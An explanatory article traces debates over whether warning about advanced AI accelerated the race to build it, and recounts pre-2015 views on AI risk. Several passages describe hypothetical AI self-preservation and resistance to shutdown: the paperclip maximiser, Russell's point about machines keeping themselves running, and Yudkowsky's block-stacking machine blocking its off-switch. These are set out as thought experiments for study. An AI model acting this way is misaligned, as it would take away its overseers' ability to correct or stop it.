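# Does spreading concern about advanced AI risk speed up the race to build it?

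## What does it mean for concern to speed up a race?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. It is also called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, when it far exceeds any human, superintelligence. Malo Bourgon, who runs a research institute that opposes building superintelligence, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that most of the biggest AI companies have said publicly that they are trying to build it.

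Some researchers and philosophers regard building advanced AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They usually argue that machines much cleverer than people might pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and that nobody would be able to stop them. Since the early 2010s, people with this concern have disagreed about tactics. Some expect companies, governments and the public to slow down once they understand the danger, while others expect them to compete harder.

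Either outcome is possible because explaining how a machine could overpower humanity also means explaining that it would be extraordinarily powerful. Some listeners back off because of the danger, while others want the power. Still others accept the whole warning but speed up anyway, because they conclude that somebody will build the machine and that it had better be them. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, relays a cynical version of this point from the writer Brian Chau, who argues that nobody believes a company that calls itself exciting, but a company that confesses its products might take over the world sounds both modest and exciting. Alexander was not sure whether that was too cynical.

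### Concern, racing and the main organisations

In this debate, concern is the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It differs from the expectation that AI will be powerful or profitable, although almost everyone who is concerned also expects AI to be powerful. An investor who puts a billion dollars into computer chips after trying a good chatbot is acting on an expectation of profit, so the investment is not evidence about the effects of concern.

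A company or government is racing when it develops AI faster, or with less care, than it would if no rival were trying to get there first. A firm that hurries only because its customers are waiting is not racing. Racers typically reason, as an essay in TIME put it, that if a safer laboratory pauses, the future may end up in the hands of a more reckless one. They may be wrong. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), the researcher Katja Grace grants that AI developers are going fast and calling it a race, but argues that going fast is not clearly in their own interest.

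Five organisations recur in the story:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky then decided he had been wrong to assume that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making such AI safe.
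- The Future of Humanity Institute was a research centre at Oxford University, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024.
- DeepMind is a London AI company that Google bought in 2014; its mission statement, which *AGI in sight* quotes, is to "solve intelligence".
- OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, makes ChatGPT.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models.

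DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models of their time. People worried about AI helped create all three.

### Four things that "accelerate" can mean

People worried about AI risk care about speed because safety research takes time. In early 2023, Alexander made a rough estimate of the time lost, using forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus. Forecasters there had expected superintelligence around 2043, but moved the date to 2031 after a run of impressive products. If the forecasters were right, the people working out how to control such systems had eight years left instead of twenty, though Alexander suspected them of overreacting. But a single arrival date doesn't distinguish between several different changes, and concern need not push them all in the same direction.

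**An earlier start.** Useful technologies can go years before anyone tries hard to develop them. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. If a warning leads someone to start working on AI in the second year of such a gap instead of the eleventh, everything that depends on their work happens sooner.

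**More competitors** can speed up a race. A new company adds its own research and gives the existing companies a rival to beat. Alexander observes that OpenAI caught up with DeepMind, and that at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within a few months of OpenAI's GPT models. In his view, none gained a commanding lead, and they merely moved forward together.

A race can also speed up when existing competitors get **more money and computing power**, even if no new ones join. Richard Ngo, a former employee of both DeepMind and OpenAI, describes the scale in *What just happened?* (2026), his history of AI safety research. He cites figures that AI investment made up 39% of real growth in US gross domestic product in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now have larger capital spending than the whole world's investment in oil and natural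 gas production.

**Less care at each step.** A developer can gain time by testing less, or by releasing the next system before anyone understands the last one. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot for its Bing search engine the following February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them. Taking less care can make the race more dangerous even if it doesn't change when advanced AI arrives.

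Slowing down can also mean several things. Grace includes a general drop in the pace of AI research, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to particular kinds of system until their builders can be confident they are safe. Either of the last two could happen while total spending rose.

Suppose a warning about AI persuades a legislature to found a national laboratory, so that the country will not depend on foreign companies, and to require every developer to test each new model for six months before release. The race then has another competitor and more money, but each new model takes longer to release and gets more scrutiny. A critic and a supporter of the warning could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether it sped up the race, because the critic counts laboratories and the supporter counts the months between releases.

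### The early policy of avoiding publicity

For years, many of the people most worried about AI avoided publicity, partly because they thought it might start a race. They feared an attention hazard, which is harm done by drawing people's attention to a dangerous possibility they would otherwise have overlooked. Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, summed up the old attitude there as "Don't talk too much about how powerful AI could get", because other people would only get excited and go faster. The attitude predated her, so her account was secondhand, but she understood that it had prevailed for a long time. The reader she was answering had gone further and assumed it would be a nightmare if a tenth of the population knew about superintelligence.

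Alexander remembers the early 2010s in much the same way. DeepMind was the first big AI company, and people working on AI safety planned to leave it alone, let it go slowly and get things right, and avoid hype. He says the founding of OpenAI ended that plan. *AGI and mainstream culture*, a forum post from outside the institutes about two *Doctor Who* episodes that touched on AGI, favored keeping AGI out of popular culture as far as possible so that safety research could catch up. One reader replied that the forum had no power over popular culture.

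That reply has some force, because the silence was never complete. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by an AI researcher, describes Stuart Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook, speaking about the danger on a conference panel in 2013. In April 2014, Russell published an article on it with the physicist Max Tegmark and Stephen Hawking, then the best-known scientist alive. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed a few months later, and in October Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". So even more than eight years before ChatGPT, only some of the people worried about AI were following the policy of avoiding publicity.

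Fear of a race was only one reason for keeping quiet. In the forum discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), an organiser of volunteer projects said that the movement's thinkers had very little faith in public debate and had sometimes discouraged broad outreach. Another participant's explanation was that the community was tiny and voters cared far more about the economy and health care than about AGI. One of the experts interviewed for *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* said that mistrust of governments also played a part.

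Several people have since called the quiet years a mistake. Three of those experts said that the movement had underestimated its chances of winning over the public and getting policy passed. Grace, whose complaint is more about action than publicity, thinks it was a mistake to dismiss efforts to slow AI down with so little thought. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) treats the original worry more sympathetically, noting that Bostrom's bestseller partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But it argues that by working behind the scenes, the movement left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals are now filling.

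MIRI had aimed its outreach mostly at technical people, but in 2023 it made policy and public communication its main work, after non-specialists took its warnings better than it had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was TIME's most visited page for a week, and the chief executives of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Duleba explained that many at MIRI thought AI had by then captured so much energy and attention that it was too late for silence to help. That explanation does not imply that silence was wrong in 2010.

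At least one commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* thinks the early worriers were nerds with little political talent, and that a push for publicity or policy might have produced more events that backfired, like the conference in Puerto Rico that the commenter blames for OpenAI. The commenter's disagreement with the critics is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened if the movement had been louder in the 2000s and 2010s.

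### Four answers

Asked what spreading concern does to the race, people give one of four answers.

Some say that spreading concern about advanced AI speeds up the race to build it. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that doomsday talk, with its image of an all-powerful machine, spurs nations to compete for that machine and encourages investment. A related complaint is about what the worried people did themselves. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj points to people who feared advanced AI and ended up in key jobs at companies developing it. Concern might therefore speed up a race through how its audience responds or through what the concerned people do.

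Others say that spreading concern slows the race, or would if the concern spread far enough. MIRI now works on this assumption, since its stated objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

Others say that concern about AI risk matters little compared with profit and technical progress. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* thought that AI would have evolved much the same way without the safety movement, and that companies would have done much of the movement's work anyway, because customers do not want a product they cannot understand.

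The remaining answer is that the effect depends on who becomes concerned and what they come to believe. One company director may come to believe that AI is dangerous for everyone, including its owner, while another comes to believe that it is dangerous in a rival's hands. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a mathematical study of a related question, finds that public knowledge of how capable each competitor is makes a race more dangerous under some conditions and safer under others.

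### Compared with what?

All four answers are claims about a counterfactual, what would have happened without the event whose effect is in question. A commenter under Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* wrote that, "counterfactuals and uncertainties aside," the AI safety community created the race to AGI. Without the counterfactual, though, we can say only that people warned about AI and then companies raced to build it.

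Suppose a warning leads a billionaire to fund an AI company in 2015, and that without the warning someone else would have founded a similar company in 2017. The warning then brought that company's work forward by about two years, but it did not cause everything the company went on to do. If nobody else would have founded a similar company, the warning had a much larger effect. The company's records might show exactly why the billionaire funded it without showing what other people would have done otherwise.

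Whether something would have happened anyway can also depend on whether one imagines removing a single company or the whole movement concerned about AI risk. Ngo expects that the team behind ChatGPT justified the launch by reasoning that someone else would do it if they did not. But he points out that the others most likely to do it were also researchers who said they were motivated by safety, and they were using the same excuse. If any one of these groups had been absent, the others might have filled the gap, but without all of them the field might look quite different.

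Ngo concludes from this that people with a career or a reputation at stake can nearly always find a way the past could have gone in which their own work did good, because there are so many to choose from. One reader of his series of posts, *What just happened?*, raised the same problem for Ngo's own view. If he thought safety research had advanced AI's capabilities more than its safety, what did he think the balance would have been with no public attempt at safety research? Another suggested that calling attention to the importance of AGI will inevitably make some people race towards it, in which case the greater progress on capabilities might not prove that anyone had made a mistake.

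Concern about AI risk and spending on AI can also rise together because something else caused both. According to Ngo, the release of ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into AI, and *Timeline of AI safety* dates the start of an AI "arms race" to it. MIRI credits the same release with making policymakers and the public more willing to discuss extinction. So spending and concern would have risen together in 2023 even if neither had affected the other.

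## How was the study of advanced AI risk regarded before 2015?

Warnings about advanced AI are much older than the race to build it. In December 1959, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener told a scientific meeting in Chicago that machines could surpass the people who made them. The journal *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener pointed to programs that learned checkers from past games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He was particularly worried about speed, and imagined a factory set to make as many bottles as possible, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener complained that many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers" because they assumed a machine can only give back what people put into it.

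Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program at IBM, believed just that. He replied that September that "a machine is not a genie" and that any intentions it seems to have come from its programmer (excerpted in *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Today in Science History). Two decades later, a mathematician sent him one of Wiener's milder papers to review. Samuel (1981) called it level-headed, but regretted that Wiener, who had died by then, had gone on to develop "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".

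People who later worried about advanced AI built on an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Burden and colleagues, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*).

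### Broken promises

In the early 1970s, many computer scientists took the danger seriously. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll from that time in which the AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial. Michie did not report how many had answered.

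AI's reputation fell in the early 1970s. Its founders had promised human-level machines within a few decades and had not delivered them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had already found signs of stagnation in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. A year later, James Lighthill wrote an influential and damaging report on the field for Britain's Science Research Council. Most AI researchers turned to specific scientific and engineering problems and kept human-level intelligence as a distant guiding idea. The failure also discredited warnings about human-level machines, because anyone who gave such a warning had to claim that the machines were coming, and that claim had already embarrassed the field.

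The caution lasted for decades. In 2006, a conference at Dartmouth College celebrated fifty years of AI, and every living participant in the field's founding meeting attended. The organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose more than fifty years and 41% chose never.

Even the astronomer Martin Rees, writing about threats to humanity's survival in *Our Final Century*, distanced himself from Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, the best-known prophets of superhuman machines. Vinge had warned that the machines might exterminate humanity, while Kurzweil looked forward to them. Burden and colleagues report that Rees placed both men "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared their belief to the Christian doctrine of the Rapture.

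### The 2009 panel

The nearest thing to an official verdict came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society. Its president convened a panel of leading AI researchers in 2008. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about the long-term future and to consider whether research needed guidelines. After several months of email, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering.

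The panel's chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent machines. They associated such fears with the general public, futurists and science fiction. The group that examined the question suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely these outcomes were and drawing their attention to nearer-term problems. Other panel members worked on some of these problems, including privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability for a machine's mistakes.

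The panel's members still broadly agreed that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do, and some wanted technical work on what an intelligence explosion would be and how likely it was. But the chairs did not report how many members held each opinion, and although they recommended sharing the reasons scientists were comfortable, they did not give them. They did note that the biologists of 1975 had faced sudden advances, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

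In 2009, some of the people best placed to raise concern about advanced AI were planning to offer reassurance instead. Selman later recalled, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, that the mood then was that the field needed careful study but no urgent action. He wrote that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

### What individual researchers said

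In 2011, Alexander Kruel, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong, began emailing researchers to ask for their views on AI risk. According to his *Interview series on risks from AI*, he told them that he was neither a journalist nor attached to a university, and that he wanted to estimate how aware academics were of the risks. He asked when human-level AI would arrive, how fast it might improve itself and how likely it was to cause human extinction.

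Kruel interviewed 37 people, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Most seem to have found extinction from AI implausible, but they did not all think human-level AI was far away. Among the 20 who gave complete forecasts, the median date for a 50% chance of it was 2035.

Some researchers were scornful of the idea. Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, put the probability of extinction from badly made AI at "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." He saw no reason why a manufactured system would have any emotional stance towards people, or any lust for power unless somebody built it in. He compared a question-answering machine to an unworldly scientist who only wants to be left alone to think. One LessWrong reader replied that this indifference was the danger, because a machine that cared only about answering a hard question would create more of itself to work on it, with no regard for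 what happened to humanity. In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, thought it more likely that "your pot plant will take over the world". He feared only AI so stupid that it killed people by accident.

Others were milder. David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina had long been surprised that people were not more concerned, but he was not worried himself because AI's problems looked so difficult. Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the field's founding researchers, called LessWrong's goals "extremely important" and wanted safety work to start immediately and grow as advanced AI came closer, but he put the chance of extinction from AI during the century at 0.01%. He also thought there was a 90% chance that machines able to do most human jobs would make themselves vastly superhuman within five years, and several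 readers found the two estimates hard to reconcile.

Some researchers preferred not to discuss advanced AI risk. One told Kruel that he was a roboticist and "not a futurist", while another thought such speculation was best left to science fiction writers. Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders and the first person Kruel wrote to, never replied.

Kruel's interviews show the range of opinion better than how common each view was. He chose the interviewees himself, and of the 27 whom AI Impacts classified, ten were working on AGI, which was then a small field. His wording may also have put people off. He asked whether it was important to make AI "provably friendly", and one reader of his *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* doubted that researchers would understand the phrase. He eventually asked about research into the risks instead. Another reader feared that the questions would make researchers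 less receptive to serious arguments. The forum's comments on the answers probably also put off at least one interviewee, who read them and concluded that "they think I'm an idiot".

### Founders and companies

Kruel wrote that he was also approaching the team behind IBM's Watson, the American military research agency DARPA and various companies. His published list does not identify anyone as speaking for a large company. One researcher declined because the policies of the company that had bought his start-up prohibited him from taking part. This silence is weak evidence of what people inside the companies believed, but it meant that most of the views expressed came from academics.

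Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an exception. He answered Kruel in 2011, which was a year after the company was formed and before Google bought it, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. He put the chance that humanity would die out within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. He thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028.

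Legg nevertheless doubted that researchers could make such a machine safe before they understood how it would work. He thought they could usefully consider some theoretical questions, but that purely abstract analysis would be very shaky. When Kruel asked about awareness of the danger, Legg said it was too low, but that raising it could do harm as well as good. By the time mainstream researchers started to worry, he said, large companies or governments might "start to secretly panic", and the world would risk "some kind of arms race". A founder of the first big AI company was therefore warning that concern might speed up a race four years before OpenAI existed.

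Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was just as open, telling a conference in Copenhagen in August 2011 that he had no doubt people would soon create a superior AI and that he was concerned it would wipe them out. The blogger who described the talk in Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) thought he looked like a nice man and wanted to tell him something intelligent, but knew too little about the topic.

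### The Müller and Bostrom survey

Kruel had published most researchers' answers under their names. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered anonymity when they sent a short questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which some researchers disliked, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. Then, assuming it would exist, they divided 100% probability among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, which was defined as an existential catastrophe.

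| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of a bad or extremely bad effect | Mean chance of an extremely bad effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
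| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The overall figures overrepresent people who were already interested in the subject. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended AGI conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. They counted a few people in more than one group. They wrote in the invitation that Bostrom would use the results in a book on superintelligence, which may have attracted some people and put off others. Dreyfus refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire, because he thought talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI".

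To find out whether sceptics had avoided their survey, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to answer, and three did. Two were from the most-cited group, and both expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than that group's average respondent. Three replies are too few to show whether sceptics had avoided the survey.

The most-cited authors are the best guide to established opinion, although only 29 of them replied. They were more hopeful than the AGI researchers, giving a 60% chance of a good or extremely good effect. But they also gave an average chance of 8% to an existential catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with the reassurance that the 2009 panel wanted to offer. A few very high answers can raise an average even when most are low, and "existential catastrophe" covers more than the extinction that Kruel asked about. Anonymity may also have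 made it easier to admit some worry. Müller and Bostrom wanted readers to take the findings "with some grains of salt", as a measure of perception and not a reliable forecast, but argued that the results were reason enough to study the risks.

### How opinion changed from 2013 to January 2015

About five years after his panel, Selman noticed a change among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He attributed it mainly to machines finally beginning to see and hear. Many researchers had given up on neural networks, which learn from examples, but these were now succeeding thanks to far more data and computing power. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* describes an "extraordinary revival of interest", with 160,000 students drawn to an introductory AI course that Stanford opened to the internet. Selman also listed commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu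 "at a scale never seen before in our field". If he was right, the same advances that brought money into AI also made some researchers more concerned about it.

The people warning about AI risk were changing too. *Timeline of AI safety* describes the subject before 2013 as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology. Around this time, the Singularity Institute renamed itself MIRI and sold the "Singularity" brand.

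Stuart Russell, the textbook author who spoke out in 2013, was harder to dismiss as a fringe figure. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces a statement in which he worried about machines that are very good at making decisions, not about "spooky emergent consciousness". He argued that the goals people give such a machine may not quite match human values, which are hard to pin down. He also argued that a sufficiently capable machine will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, whatever its goals, because both help it to succeed. Hayes had asked why a machine would have any feelings about humanity, but Russell's argument did not depend on it having any.

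In April 2014, Russell, Hawking, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek took the argument to newspaper readers. In their article, they used the release of the science fiction film *Transcendence* to ask whether people were taking AI seriously enough. They wrote that success in creating AI could be "the biggest event in human history" and warned that it might also be the last. They argued that AI's effects would depend in the short term on who controlled it and in the long term on whether anyone could control it.

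Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then set out the case at book length. One of its main claims is that great intelligence can serve any goal, however silly. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to interfere, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Telling it to make only a million does not solve the problem, because the machine can never be quite certain how many it has made and might turn the planet into equipment for checking the count.

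The book won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. AI researchers were less receptive, according to David Krueger, who was entering the field at the time. He recalled in 2026 that his colleagues widely criticised the book and often dismissed it as "philosophy". They wrote Russell off as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the older approach that neural networks were replacing. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures in neural networks, all played down the danger when journalists asked. This account is one participant's memory from more than a decade later, and Krueger already agreed with Russell.

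Many of the critics thought the subject premature. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to Krueger, Bengio soon moved from calling the concern nonsense to accepting that a few people should think about it, though he saw more pressing problems. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* quotes a review by Scott Alexander, who found the sceptics repeatedly making two points that he agreed with. They said that AI was nowhere near human level, with no obvious path to it, and that anyone who demanded bans on AI research was an idiot.

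Some of the argument was therefore about when to start preparing. At a Washington discussion described in FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, a panel of AI experts rejected the idea that superintelligent machines could threaten the world tomorrow. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied that he wanted more effort on safety and was not asking anyone to stop working on AI. Someone who thought human-level AI was fifty years away could accept both points and still see no need to hurry.

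In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit less than a year old, brought together academics, people from AI companies and people worried about AI in Puerto Rico. An open letter that month called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. It did not call for a halt, so researchers who thought talk of extinction was premature could still sign it. Signatories could support research into verifying how AI systems behave, which even the sceptical panel of 2009 had favoured, without endorsing Bostrom's forecasts.

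Selman wrote in his slides that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching but had no consensus on what to do about it. The biologists of 1975 could contain dangerous experiments and ban some of them. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the underlying technology would be much harder because self-driving cars need it too. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, including separate programs to monitor them.

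Krueger noticed that people's manners changed more than their beliefs. By about 2016, strangers at conferences seldom mocked him when he said he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. A typical reply was "That's cool", followed by a description of their own work on computer vision or another specialty. If he asked whether they were worried too, they usually said "not really" and went back to their own research.

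## Was the study held back by academic culture or by lack of money?

Few people studied advanced AI risk before 2015, and those who did disagreed about why there were so few of them. Some blamed the way academics choose their problems, and others blamed a lack of funders. The answer matters for judging the old policy of avoiding publicity, because a rich donor could have funded more research quietly, but making the subject respectable would have required talking about it.

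Five people debated this question on 27 October 2013, and MIRI (2014) later published an edited transcript. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow at MIRI, and Luke Muehlhauser was its executive director. Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford University, where Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. All five belonged to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, so none of them spoke for the academics who had heard about the subject and decided not to pursue it.

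### What academics lacked

Karnofsky thought academics mainly lacked cause neutrality, which means choosing what to work on by how much it matters. Even brilliant academics, he thought, picked their problems "somewhat randomly" and showed their brilliance only after choosing them. He expected good researchers to do good work on AI risk if something other than its importance drew them to it. In other subjects, he had seen people say stupid things at first because they were only dabbling, then get much smarter once the field had a little credibility. He wanted the safety of advanced AI to become a field like string theory because he thought the problem was far too hard for a small team that Yudkowsky had trained himself.

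Yudkowsky agreed that cause neutrality was rare, but he thought roughly five other things were also missing. One was the habit of attacking your own ideas. He said that experts in computer security invent a scheme and then try to break it, whereas people who proposed ways to make advanced AI safe hardly ever asked how their proposals could fail. Another was treating the future like any other scientific question. He found that most people stopped using the skills they had learned in the laboratory when the conversation turned to advanced AI.

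The others were not convinced. Karnofsky said that criticising your own ideas is standard practice in research, and that people skipped it here because they didn't take the subject seriously. Amodei said the argument was circular because all of Yudkowsky's examples came from a field too undeveloped to have attracted many good people. Steinhardt suspected Yudkowsky of judging people by whether they agreed with things he considered settled, and thought nobody should judge newcomers by what they proposed in their first hundred hours. Yudkowsky replied that he saw almost nobody making progress, and trusted that observation more than any theory of why. Karnofsky admitted that neither side was making a testable claim.

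They also discussed a theory that time would solve the problem. Nobody took the danger seriously yet, but under this theory everyone would after a watershed when people agreed that advanced AI was imminent. Amodei said he had offered this theory himself. Karnofsky thought it might be true, but he also thought MIRI could raise the subject's profile among the right academics without waiting. Yudkowsky was willing to discuss a watershed "in 30 years" but did not want to plan around one.

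The Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, had tried to win over academics and failed, and Yudkowsky said this had shaped much of his strategy. Amodei had looked at some of Foresight's ideas about tiny computers and found them unconvincing on physical grounds. If other scientists felt the same way, Foresight's failure shows only that scientists reject arguments they think are wrong.

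Muehlhauser was puzzled by the dispute, since he saw much of his daily work as engaging academics. He thought the more substantial disagreement was about secrecy. Anyone who learned how to build a safe advanced AI would also have learned a good deal about building advanced AI in general, and somebody might use that knowledge to build an unsafe one. Yudkowsky estimated that 90% of the work on a safe system would consist of building the AI to an unusually rigorous standard. He even had mixed feelings about good news for academic research in general. Fear of speeding up AI therefore gave MIRI a reason, unrelated to academics' shortcomings, to keep some work from them.

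### Whether a clear description was enough

If an academic did become interested, Amodei thought MIRI would only need to explain in plain English what the problem was and why people should care about it, because academics were smart enough to do the rest. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve 50% or 80% of a problem before anyone else would take it up. The summary that MIRI (2014) published with the transcript lists Steinhardt on Amodei's side, but during the conversation he conceded that Yudkowsky's way would attract more people, because someone given a mostly solved problem could get a paper out of it with little work.

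They then tried it out, more or less by accident. Yudkowsky described a machine whose goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible. Switching it off would mean a lower stack, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. He asked how to design a machine that pursues its goal without having that reason. Steinhardt proposed a program that checks an input every thousand steps and halts if it reads a one. Yudkowsky objected that this was a fact about the computer and not about the mind running on it, which could still put a hand in front of the switch or build itself a new computer without a switch.

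After several more attempts, Steinhardt thought he understood the problem, but he thought it was the wrong one to work on at that point because it depended on other unsolved problems. Amodei was right that a trained computer scientist could start formalising an English description on the spot, but Steinhardt's first version missed the point even with Yudkowsky there to correct him.

### "Cultural distance"

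Steinhardt gave Muehlhauser his own explanation on 21 January 2014. According to the paraphrased notes MIRI (2014) published, he thought "cultural distance" and poor communication were perhaps bigger obstacles for MIRI than inferential distance, the number of steps of argument separating one person's beliefs from another's.

Researchers would tell Muehlhauser that advanced AI was 300 years away, but when he asked whether they had read anything on the question, they had not. Steinhardt found their attitude more reasonable, because people who worked in AI had no reason to think MIRI had better data. The date also made little difference to their work, since they would tackle the next problem whether advanced AI was 30 or 100 years away. Academics often leave an important problem alone until they have the tools for it. Some of those who did listen to MIRI thought, as Steinhardt did, that its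 favourite topics, such as the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent makes decisions, had nothing to do with AI safety.

The October conversation has a good example of the distance. Yudkowsky said that old-style neural networks were still around "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt answered that neural networks were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky had a particular style of network in mind, but a machine learning researcher hearing this would probably have concluded that MIRI was not following the field.

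Steinhardt advised talking about software. AI systems were becoming more autonomous and people relied on them more, so researchers needed ways to prevent unacceptable errors, and people could see that without believing in superintelligence. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar under the title "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people had been unenthusiastic because they feared the idea would attract researchers to work of hardly any value. Muehlhauser had a related worry from MIRI's workshops, that people who treated MIRI's problems as logic puzzles could work all day on something very close to the subject and produce nothing useful for safety.

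### Budgets before 2015

In 2013, MIRI had enough money for the work it was doing. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show revenue of $1.72 million and spending of $0.70 million. MIRI ended the year with net assets of $1.78 million, enough for two and a half years at that rate of spending, though not all of it was cash. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists a gift of $525,000 in cryptocurrency from the programmer Jed McCaleb, and MIRI had sold about a quarter of it by March 2014.

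The study was much shorter of people than of money. In MIRI's *2014 in review* (2015), Muehlhauser wrote that the year had begun with one full-time technical researcher and "very few people available to do the work". The research programme then grew more slowly than he had hoped, mostly because he lacked staff to run new recruitment efforts. He had also dropped an ambitious fundraising target to concentrate on recruiting, and he still thought that was the right choice.

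Money mattered in less direct ways. McCaleb's gift let the research programme move faster than Muehlhauser had planned. The rest of MIRI's income depended on a small circle of donors. It received no grants from foundations in 2013, and 21 of about 35 larger donors who answered a questionnaire had discovered it through Yudkowsky's blog posts. A charity with such narrow support may hesitate to promise anyone a long-term job. MIRI also paid modestly (Muehlhauser's salary was $67,000 in 2014), so low pay may explain some of the shortage of people.

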